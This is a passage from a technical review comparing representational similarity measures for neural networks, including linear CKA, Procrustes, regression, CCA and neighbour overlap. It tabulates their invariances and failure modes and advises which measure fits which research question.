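| Measure | Differences it ignores | What it weights | Main failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Rotation, overall scale, common shift | Pairs of components, by the product of their variances | Small components hardly count; a few displaced points can decide the score; few inputs inflate it unless debiased; few neurons lower it |
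| Procrustes similarity | Same as CKA | Pairs of components, by the square root of that product | Large components and displaced points matter less than in CKA, but still a lot; few inputs inflate it |
| Linear regression | Any invertible linear map of the predicting system | The predicted system's components by variance, the other's equally | Small components of the predicted system hardly count; with more features than inputs it fits anything, unless tested on new inputs |
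| CCA | Any invertible linear map of either system | All components equally | Noise in small components lowers it; with more features than inputs it finds perfect matches |
| Neighbour overlap | Everything except which inputs are nearest to each other | Every input equally | Large components still dominate the distances; the result depends on the number of neighbours relative to n |

Of the five measures, neighbour overlap is the least affected by displaced points. Moving one input far away changes only the few neighbour lists that include it, and moving a whole class together leaves most neighbours within the class unchanged. Its chance level also doesn't depend on the number of features.

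None of these measures corrects for confounded stimuli, and training a network to maximise any of them weakens that score as evidence.

### Which measure suits which question

The evidence favours CKA for questions about dominant structure. It matches layers well in convolutional networks, separates families of image models, and identified the right architecture in the simulated recordings. It is also a reasonable default for language models. Distance correlation did almost as well on language models and better elsewhere, so it is an easy second check.

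Regression is better for testing whether one system contains the information in another. The test should use new inputs and run in both directions, since a large representation can predict a small one even when the small one lacks most of the large one's content. A probe is more direct than any overall score for a question about one variable. Soft matching suits questions about individual units, and neighbour overlap suits questions about which inputs a system represents most similarly.

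It is less clear which measure best predicts how similarly two models will behave. Bo and colleagues found an advantage for CKA over regression, but it may depend on the untrained networks in their set. Yamins and Nayebi predict that regression would do better among networks that have all learned a hard task, but nobody has tested this. Until someone does, comparing the models' outputs on the inputs of interest is safer.

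No measure in the table can establish that two systems work by the same mechanism. Bertram and colleagues note that RSA, CKA and Procrustes "were never intended to assert mechanistic or circuit equivalence". Evidence for a shared mechanism requires experiments that change both systems, for example by disabling the same proposed component in each and checking whether their behaviour changes in the same way.
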